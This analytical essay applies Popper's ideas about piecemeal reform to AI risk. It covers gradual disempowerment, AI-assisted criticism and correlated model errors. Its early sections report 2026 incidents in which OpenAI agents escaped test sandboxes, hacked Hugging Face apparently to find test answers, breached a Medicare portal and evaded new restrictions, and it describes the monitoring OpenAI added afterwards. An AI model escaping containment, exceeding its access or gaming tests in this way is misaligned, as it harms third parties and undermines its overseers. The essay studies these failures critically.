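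The claim that our own society will notice its problems and solve them in time depends on all six conditions: agreement, visibility, stability, separability, reversibility and responsiveness. With AI, stability fails if the technology has changed by the time a remedy is ready, and separability fails if one company's precautions achieve little unless its rivals take them too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for problems being discovered late, since slow adoption leaves time to act on them, but it relies heavily on schools, hospitals and regulators to respond. Iterative deployment relies most on stability, because what a company learns from one model has to hold for the next. It also requires companies to withdraw a model that goes wrong, even if it is making money.

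### Four months of incidents

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. These incidents give a rough idea of how quickly people now notice and correct such errors.

The most serious was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and some of them broke out of the test environment. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and believed the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Stimson's *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible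 for hack for a week* (2026), OpenAI did not realise for about a week that the agents were its own. OpenAI's technical report dates this discovery to 20 July.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. Later, it paused part of the training of models meant for release, for two weeks. It also admitted that it had not been monitoring every run that used tools. Under the new system, monitoring should produce an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something suspicious, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks.

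After the attack, OpenAI also began searching its old records and found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, from documents tabled in parliament, that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency in charge until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that staff checked the inbox once a day.

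On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the new restrictions and reached a chatbot on the internet. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two hours. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October.

| Incident | Start | Discovery by OpenAI | Disclosure | First response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
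| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | To the agency on 10 September (83 days), to the public on 24 September (97 days) | Agency takes the portal offline on 15 September (88 days) |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 20 July (11 days) | By Hugging Face on 16 July (7 days) | OpenAI stops risky runs soon after 20 July |
| Training run | 20 September | Within minutes, as alleged | By 25 September (5 days) | Staff stop the run after about two hours, as alleged |

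### How the six assumptions fared

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the first incident, 11 days to discover the second and minutes to discover the third, which is the kind of improvement Popper would have hoped for. The company found a gap in its monitoring, spent money to close it and caught the next escape much sooner. But three incidents are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those cases public. No court has tested these claims.

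What had happened was easy to see once somebody looked, because computers keep detailed records. But OpenAI already had the records of the Medicare breach in June, and read them only because a different incident had embarrassed it. The Australian government did not detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an inquiry would examine why.

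Agreement was easy because nobody defended what the agents had done. The agents also did little irreparable damage. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records, and the agency could simply take an old statistics portal offline. This was partly luck. If the agent had copied and published medical records, no one could have made them private again.

The assumption of stability held up worst. The September escape happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, because the agent found a configuration error that the earlier repairs had not covered. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its research environment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's finding that these agents discovered unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. The company repaired these flaws too. Looking for one's own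 mistakes before they hurt anybody is excellent practice by Popper's standards. But these tests don't show that the next model will fail in the same ways, and a better model may find routes that this one missed.

The incidents also expose a gap in two of the optimistic arguments. The July attack came mainly from an experimental model that OpenAI had not released, so releasing models gradually could not have warned the public about it. Slow adoption did not protect the Medicare portal either, because the agent came in over the internet and the Australian agency had never adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that ordinary security measures contained the damage, which fits their emphasis on resilience.

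Separability failed in part. OpenAI could repair its own systems without waiting for anyone else, but NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that its competitors Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had broken into places they should not have. A company that pauses alone protects the public only from its own agents and may lose ground to firms that do not pause.

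Responsiveness is the hardest to judge. OpenAI stopped profitable work twice, which Brundage might not have expected. Yet it took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded, and it restarted training 11 days after the September escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. According to Inc. Russia, the company has since agreed to let METR and several other groups examine its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

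Outside pressure came later, in November, when the Australian government announced plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, with legislation due in 2027. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the attorney general's view that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. If the attorney general is right, a lack of new knowledge was not the company's main problem. NPR reports that OpenAI had failed to monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

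### Sudden harms and slow ones

Each of these incidents began on a particular day, left a record and had a victim who could complain. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI knew it was involved, and without that discovery OpenAI might never have searched the records from June. The incidents show that people can correct an AI company's mistakes fairly quickly when an outsider notices the damage and has a strong reason to publicise it.

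Investigators may have none of this help when a harm is slow. Suppose that over ten years the staff of a ministry come to accept an AI system's recommendations without reading them. The ministry has a record of every decision, but none of the records shows a breach, and no day's decisions look much worse than those of the day before. An investigator could not count the days from the start of the harm to its discovery, as in the table, because there would be no agreed start. The same would be true of gradual disempowerment, if it happened.

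The ministry would at least have ten years to notice, while Hugging Face had a few days. The ministry could send some cases to officials who haven't seen the system's recommendation, and compare their decisions with the system's. But it would have to start while staff could still judge a case unaided, before anything had gone wrong to make the check seem necessary.

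## Whether a gradual loss of human influence counts as a concrete evil

Popper's reformer starts from an evil that somebody can point to, and it isn't obvious that gradual disempowerment involves one. If it happens, it could consist largely of changes that people make because they work. For example, a ministry whose staff stop checking an AI system's recommendations may well serve the public better than before.

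### Why institutions serve the people they need

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. Another is that these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and the customers have money mainly because they work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it a reason to educate its citizens and keep them fairly content. Ideas need people to spread them, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to die out.

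AI could remove the need that firms and states have for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others, but AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. Firms that kept human staff would then lose business to firms that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would depend less on its citizens, as governments with large oil revenues do now. People could still vote and shop, but with less effect. Consumers would control a smaller share of spending, strikes would no longer put pressure on employers, and ministers would sign laws that AI had drafted and few people could understand.

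Losses in one area would also speed up losses in the others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising that make further automation easier. Some remedies could backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost their work, for example, it gains power over them. None of this requires a conspiracy or a power-seeking AI. In the milder version, people grow richer while directing less and less of the economy, and in the worst, they can't afford food or energy. Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss could become permanent and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

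The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people's influence depends on their being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians seek their support because they vote. Norway was a democracy for decades before it found oil, and it has remained one. But both examples come from states where human officials and soldiers carry out the result of an election. No country has yet replaced them with machines, so the effect on people's influence is unknown.

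Popper distrusted prophecies but had no objection to a forecast that depends on conditions people can change. Kulveit and colleagues make a forecast of this kind, although their argument resembles a prophecy because competition seems to drive the outcome whatever people want. They describe what will happen if institutions keep replacing people, and they suggest ways to intervene.

### One ministry over ten years

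Suppose that a ministry pays disability benefits and employs 1,000 officials to decide claims. It automates the work in four steps:

| Year | What the ministry does | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An AI system drafts each decision and an official signs it | The wait falls from eleven weeks to one, and there are half as many mistakes |
| 4 | Officials now sign almost every draft, so the ministry dismisses 800 of them | The savings pay for higher benefits |
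| 7 | The system also decides appeals | Appeals take a day, but few claimants learn why they lost |
| 10 | The system drafts the rules as well as applying them | A new minister orders a change and can't tell whether it has happened |

In year 1 the ministry's new system meets none of the criteria for a concrete evil, since it has no victims who could report it or ask others to remove it. Claimants get their money ten weeks sooner, and hardly anyone would want to go back. To stop the system, a reformer would have to ask sick people to wait longer to protect an influence they might never lose. Popper objected when utopians asked one generation to suffer for the next, and he could make the same objection here.

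This is a good reason not to ban the system in year 1, but it doesn't show that the later steps are harmless. By year 10 something has clearly gone wrong, and most of the officials who could have run the ministry without the system left six years earlier. A reformer who waits for a concrete evil may not find one until it is very hard to correct.

### Ordinary evils with ordinary remedies

Alternatively, gradual disempowerment may be only a name for several familiar evils. The 800 officials who lose their jobs in year 4 can complain, and the government can support and retrain them. The claimants who lose their appeals in year 7 without learning why can also complain, and parliament can give them the right to a hearing before a human. Reformers could make both reforms without deciding whether humanity as a whole is losing influence.

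Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how well this can work. From 2016 the government used a simple automated method, far less advanced than modern AI, to find people it thought had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so anyone who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have cheated. People began to complain within months, journalists reported their stories, and legal aid lawyers took cases to court. In November 2019 the government conceded that one of these debts was unlawful, and the next year it agreed to refund about 470,000 of them. The victims had to wait more than three years, and the government won an election in the meantime, but they got the error corrected.

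But suppose that parliament solves both problems in the invented ministry. The former officials have good new jobs, and every claimant who wants a hearing gets one. The ministry still no longer needs 1,000 people to carry out its orders, and those people could have refused an order or told a newspaper about it. Say that an unlawful order once had to pass through 40 regional managers, and that each had a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, whatever the others did. The chance that at least one of *n* managers would expose it is:

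1 − 0.95^*n*

With 40 managers this is about 87 per cent. It falls to 64 per cent with 20 managers, 40 per cent with 10 and 10 per cent with 2. This loss has no victims as long as the government gives no unlawful orders, so nobody would complain about it.

The 5 per cent may be too generous. Before Robodebt began, government lawyers advised that the method would be unlawful unless parliament changed the law, and officials went ahead anyway. Human staff are a less reliable safeguard than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, so less may be lost by replacing them than the calculation implies, though the loss would still include something that no list of individual grievances would show.

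### Rulers whom people can dismiss but not direct

Popper thought that losing the power to remove rulers was among the worst evils, whether or not anyone suffered from it. In year 10 the citizens still formally have this power, since they can vote the government out. But an election can't correct the policy if the new minister can't change how the system decides claims.

This account of what is wrong is more convincing. The loss already exists, and somebody can check for it by ordering a change and seeing whether the decisions change accordingly. The account also explains why year 10 would be bad even if every claimant were satisfied, just as a town that depends on a single, kind employer is in danger before he has mistreated anybody.

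A gradual loss of human influence is hard to identify as a concrete evil because it is a matter of degree. Ministers have always struggled to control their departments, so a reformer would have to show that the automated ministry is harder to direct than the old one was. It might even be easier at first, since a minister can change one program more quickly than the habits of 1,000 people. The reformer would also have to persuade voters to care about the loss of control while their benefits arrive on time.

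### Whether people notice

Some evidence on whether people complain when they lose influence comes from their conversations with chatbots. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. (Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.) They looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways:

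- **Reality distortion:** the user could come to believe something false. For example, Claude confirmed some people's belief that their relatives or the government were spying on them.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user could adopt the AI's moral judgments in place of their own, as when Claude declared somebody's partner "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** the user could act against their own values, for instance by sending a lover messages that Claude had written word for word.

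Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 cases daily. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1 per cent for software development. These figures measure the potential for harm. Signs of actual harm were rarer, at 0.048 per cent for false beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. The researchers consider these underestimates, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

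The researchers looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not establish why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group may have started leaving ratings.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and to conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They gave much lower ratings when they had acted or judged against their own values, and often said they regretted it.

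This suggests that people complain when a harm produces a result they can see, such as an angry reply to a message they would never have written themselves. They are less likely to complain when the harm affects the beliefs they would use to recognise it. The widows in Bengal who did not report their poor health may have been in a similar position. A claimant who loses her benefits will probably protest, but a voter who learns about the ministry only from the ministry's own AI system may not know that anything is wrong.

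The study doesn't show that humans are losing influence over institutions, because each conversation concerns one person's beliefs and choices. People may also have good reasons to like being told what to do, as patients often do with a doctor. But the study gives a reason not to treat users' satisfaction as proof that nothing is wrong.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual disempowerment is unlikely because people would fight back. He objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that might stop them. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička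 expects some people to become dependent on AI and defend it, and others to organise against it, with different results in different countries.

He also argues that if enough people expect AI to transform society, their response could redirect its development before the technology arrives. He calls this a social singularity. The prediction would then be self-defeating, an example of Popper's Oedipus effect.

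Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict, though they discuss protest and explain why AI might help a state suppress it. His examples support him less than he thinks, because those workers were resisting a threat to their own wages. The changes in the ministry's first year threaten hardly anyone, and claimants would be more likely to protest if the government took the system away. The writers also won limits on AI use because the studios still needed their work. A strike by people nobody needs would achieve very little, so such resistance has to come early. Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that a gradual decline might continue for a long time before any unrest.

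The events of 2026 are better evidence for him. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI research might soon become automated and then move too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

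The signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. One signatory from Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the wording helped because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Popper similarly hoped that people could agree on a next step without agreeing on an ideal.

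The letter had some effect. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. In August a forecasting group published tentative proposals for American rules in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. If so, the company gave up time to prevent a harm that had not yet happened, as Jedlička would predict. But six weeks is a short delay, and Amodei said voluntary measures were not enough.

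Voters seem to be worried too. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent too slowly. He estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. The new Congress may pass some popular measures, but the president opposes binding rules and can veto them.

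This shows that people can organise against a danger they only expect. But the signatories of the letter warned of a sudden danger. They did not mention a slow loss of influence, and the measures they wanted would do little to prevent it. A ministry could automate its benefits administration with the AI systems of 2026 even if nobody built a better one. The signatories also had influence because their companies still needed them, and they were warning that AI might soon do their work.

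### A measure that falls before people suffer

If complaints come too late, a government needs some other warning. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, how many major decisions companies leave to AI, and how complex laws have become. These measures are useful but only loosely connected to the loss of influence. Labour's share can fall for many other reasons. A company that lets AI make most of its decisions may still be able to overrule it, while another may have a manager who approves every decision without reading it.

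A better indicator would measure directly whether people can still correct the system. Every year, auditors could hide 200 wrong decisions among the drafts that the ministry's officials sign, count how many the officials catch, and remove the rest before any letters went out. Suppose the officials catch 160 in the first year, 140 in the second and 100 in the third. With 200 errors a year, chance alone would rarely produce a fall as large as the last one. A year before it planned to dismiss most of its officials, the ministry would therefore know that they were no longer checking properly.

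Auditors could also test whether a minister can still direct the system. They could choose a small change to the rules, apply it to some old claims by hand, and compare the results with the system's. If nobody at the ministry could do the work by hand, that alone would be a warning. Other departments could run similar tests, and parliament could compare the results from year to year.

These tests would not detect every kind of disempowerment. For example, they don't measure who controls the economy or where people get their ideas. But they make part of a vague fear about the future measurable now, and a falling score is a problem that a piecemeal reformer can work on.

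Parliament would have to decide in advance what happens when the score falls. It could forbid the ministry to dismiss any more officials until its officials again catch at least 120 of the 200 errors. This rule would be unpopular in year 3, because claimants would be getting paid in a week and the officials would look like a waste of money.

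## Whether AI systems can help a society correct itself

The auditors in the invented ministry planted wrong decisions to find out whether officials still caught mistakes. An AI system might catch more mistakes than the officials do, since it could read every decision the ministry makes and then review the laws as well. If AI systems criticised governments and companies well enough, a society might keep correcting itself even after many of its human critics had gone.

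Popper's philosophy leaves room for the hope that AI systems can help a society correct itself, because he never thought that good criticism required a special kind of mind. Some sociologists had argued that physicists can be objective fairly easily, but that only a few detached intellectuals can be objective about society. Popper answered in 1970 that physicists are no more impartial than anyone else. He argued that science is objective because scientists publish their theories and rivals eager to refute them look for mistakes.

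### What critics have to supply

Criticism can correct a society's mistakes only if the critics' own errors are at least partly independent. A hundred critics who learned from the same faulty textbook will all miss its errors.

People must also be able to answer the critics. Popper thought that anyone who holds a theory should defend it against mistaken criticism. They can't do this if the critic gives no reasons, or gives more than anyone could answer. Popper thought his opponents in the positivism dispute had done the second, drowning his short paper "in an ocean of words".

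In politics, criticism must also reach someone with the power to act on it. A physicist who accepts an objection can change her own theory, but a clerk who finds a fault in an insurance fund has to get a minister to change the rules.

### Where AI has helped

The best-known experiment on AI and group discussion tested a system for finding common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2024 and called it the "Habermas Machine", after Jürgen Habermas, one of Popper's critics. Members of small British groups wrote down their opinions on a public question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators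 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points.

This could help people agree on which evil to tackle first. But a group can also agree on something false, and the system searched for statements that people would accept, whether or not the statements were true.

The same year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether AI could reduce people's false beliefs. About 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory told a chatbot their reasons, and it argued against them over three rounds. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Most people who hold such theories have probably never met anyone with the patience and the facts to answer their particular reasons.

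The largest test so far is on the social network X, where volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts. X shows a note to everybody only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such system for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, but the advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right.

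X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones, 13 per cent against 18. The AI could start only after users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes were rated slightly more helpful. Helpfulness may differ from accuracy.

X's owner now runs its own AI writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by company employees, reports that it wrote 52 per cent of the notes X showed in June 2026. On 30 per cent of the posts that received a note, no AI system had proposed one, so human volunteers were still noticing things that the AI writers had missed or left alone.

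X has also begun to combine human and AI writers. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature introduced in February in which the company's AI drafts a note and volunteers rate it and suggest changes, much as Tessler's groups did.

### More claims than anyone can answer

AI systems can persuade people of false beliefs as well as correct them. Costello and others reported in 2026 that a chatbot told to promote conspiracy theories was about as effective as one told to refute them.

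Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with the best human persuaders they could find. They arranged nearly 19,000 text conversations, mostly about British policy, without telling people whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by about 8 points out of 100, and the AI systems by about 13. In another experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

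The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This is the same problem as Popper's ocean of words, because nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and a private conversation has no rival present to check them.

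When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A single conversation may therefore have little lasting effect, but nobody yet knows the effect of daily conversations.

Similar language models performed well on X, and in private conversation they performed well enough to be dangerous. On X, an AI writer must publish one short claim, with its sources, for people who disagree with each other to read. In a private chat, the result depends entirely on the operator's instructions to the system. Whether AI improves criticism therefore depends heavily on the institution around it, a point Popper also made about physicists.

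### Nine critics who make the same mistakes

Using many AI systems guards against the errors of any one of them only if they make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, so AI critics may become less independent as they improve.

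A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose *k* critics each estimate the harm that a policy does. Their errors are equally large on average, with variance σ², and any two critics' errors have correlation ρ. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the critics always make the same mistake. The variance of the critics' average error is:

σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

For *n* critics with unrelated errors it would be σ²/*n*. The *k* correlated critics are therefore worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

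*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

| Number of critics | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.39 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Any number | No limit | At most 10 | At most 2.6 |

The last column uses the average correlation of 0.39 between models' errors that Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases.

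Human panels did better, at roughly 4 to 6 independent votes, but the comparison is biased in their favor. Kohli simulated the panels by drawing at random from people's answers, and he defined the right answer as the one most people gave.

If a tenth critic is no more accurate than the others but makes errors unrelated to theirs, a plain average of the ten is worth 2.6 independent critics, more than a hundred of the original kind. Giving the tenth critic its proper weight raises this to 3.2. A society with many AI critics would therefore gain more from one dockworker who knows how employers hire on the docks than from another ninety models.

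A panel of AI judges can be useful even when its members share errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges of product descriptions were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they beat every individual judge. Choosing the members well also helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with weaker models that made different mistakes. This made the panels more diverse and slightly more accurate.

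A majority vote among AI systems can also reject a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. At least one model was right on 98 per cent of the questions. In Popper's account, scientists do not settle disputes by majority vote, because one good counterexample can defeat a theory that everybody else accepts. A government using several AI systems would do better to have a dissenting system cite the statute, and then check it, than to rely on the majority.

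AI writing assistants may also make human critics more alike. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. The assistant changed both what those people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. If most people draft their thoughts with the same few systems, they will begin to share those systems' errors, and it will be harder to find critics whose errors are different.

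### When criticism costs nothing

Officials also need time to read what critics send them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, submitted 1,001 computer-written comments to a US government website about a proposed change to health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all comments, and people who tried to distinguish them from human-written ones did no better than chance. Weiss withdrew them, but somebody with a stake in the decision would have had no reason to do so.

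AI has both helped and hindered efforts to find and fix faults in curl, a free program that moves data between computers. In 2025 a researcher used AI tools to find dozens of real faults, which impressed curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In January 2026 Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because checking the many worthless reports, often written by AI, had exhausted his small team.

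X deals with this problem by limiting how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on the share of its notes that people rate helpful minus the share they rate unhelpful. A writer that scores 20 per cent may submit 500 notes a day, and one that scores 10 per cent may submit only 50. This discourages notes that waste people's time, but it would also silence a critic who was right about something most people were not ready to hear, as the abolitionists were in 1791.

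### Finding an error and deciding what to do about it

Takahashi (2026) argues in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* that people who see the world differently notice different errors, and that AI should help them understand one another without deciding for them. The theory is untested, but it usefully distinguishes between detecting errors, selecting which ones to act on, and adjusting. For a government, this means asking whether AI can find errors, who decides which ones matter, and whether people can still enforce a correction.

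AI systems can already find many well-defined errors, such as a false claim in a post or a fault in a program. Deutsch denies that present systems create knowledge, but a curl developer can fix a real fault that an AI system finds whether or not he is right.

Deciding which errors matter is a different task from finding them. Say an AI system finds that the ministry pays 900 people a year who don't qualify. A stricter check would stop 600 of these payments, but would also wrongly refuse 60 disabled people. Even if the system is right about every figure, that doesn't settle whether to introduce the check. The philosopher David Estlund put the general point in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

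The best reply comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person can have authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following the first person's directions than by using his own judgment. For example, a patient lets a pharmacist decide the dose because the pharmacist is more likely to get it right. By the same argument, parliament would seem to have reason to obey an AI system that reliably corrected the government's mistakes better than parliament did.

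Raz's argument is convincing about the dose because the patient and the pharmacist want the same thing, and somebody can check whether patients recover. The 60 disabled people and the taxpayers may want different things. Parliament would also lose its way of telling whether the system was still reliable if it stopped judging for itself. Popper's objection to Plato applies here too, since deferring to the AI system that is best at finding errors is one more answer to the question of who should rule.

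In practice, it is hard to let a machine detect errors without also letting it decide which ones matter. In June 2026, X's AI writer drafted notes on about 77,000 posts from the largest set it was given, but submitted notes on only about 9,000 of them. Other AI models had rejected the rest, mostly because they predicted that people would not find the notes helpful. Miller and colleagues stress that volunteers have the final say, but volunteers can judge only the notes they see. They can also write their own notes on any post, which is a safeguard. X could add another by showing them a random sample of the rejected drafts.

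Better detection helps least when people already know about the error. Government lawyers had warned that Robodebt would be unlawful, and American cities dropped letters that their own trials had shown to work. In both cases, an AI system could only have told officials what they already knew. If people also lose the leverage that comes from being needed, society may get better at finding errors while fewer people can make anybody correct them. On X, volunteers decide which Community Notes appear only because the company lets them. The code is public, so they would probably notice if the company changed the rule for choosing notes, but they could not stop it.

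### Whether such a society would still be open

Suppose that AI systems eventually find most of a society's errors, and that people usually accept the findings. Someone could argue that this society is still open, because Popper defined openness by what people can do, and these people can still criticise any institution and vote out any government. AI might help them do both better. A claimant who could not have understood a benefits law alone could ask an AI system to explain it and help her object. Most citizens have never devised policies, and Pericles thought it enough that they could judge them.

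Popper thought that knowledge could exist without a human author. He argued in 1967 that a book of logarithms contains knowledge even if a computer produced it and nobody ever reads it. By that reasoning, whether an objection is sound does not depend on whether a person or an AI system produced it.

The case against begins with Popper's other description of the open society, as one in which individuals face personal decisions. People who accept corrections because the AI is usually right are relying on authority, much as members of a closed society rely on custom. They might be healthier and better governed, yet unable to say why any of their laws were good. They would also find it hard to notice when the systems went wrong together. If three or four companies owned all the systems, criticism would no longer be competitive in the way Popper thought objectivity required.

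Both arguments are partly right. Popper's institutions could survive in such a society, but they would protect people only if enough of them still used those institutions to disagree with the machines. That depends partly on habit, which nobody can create by designing an institution. Popper preferred a bad policy that citizens could change to the rule of a wise tyrant, so he would probably have accepted some errors that an AI system could have caught, if that was necessary to keep people looking for errors themselves.
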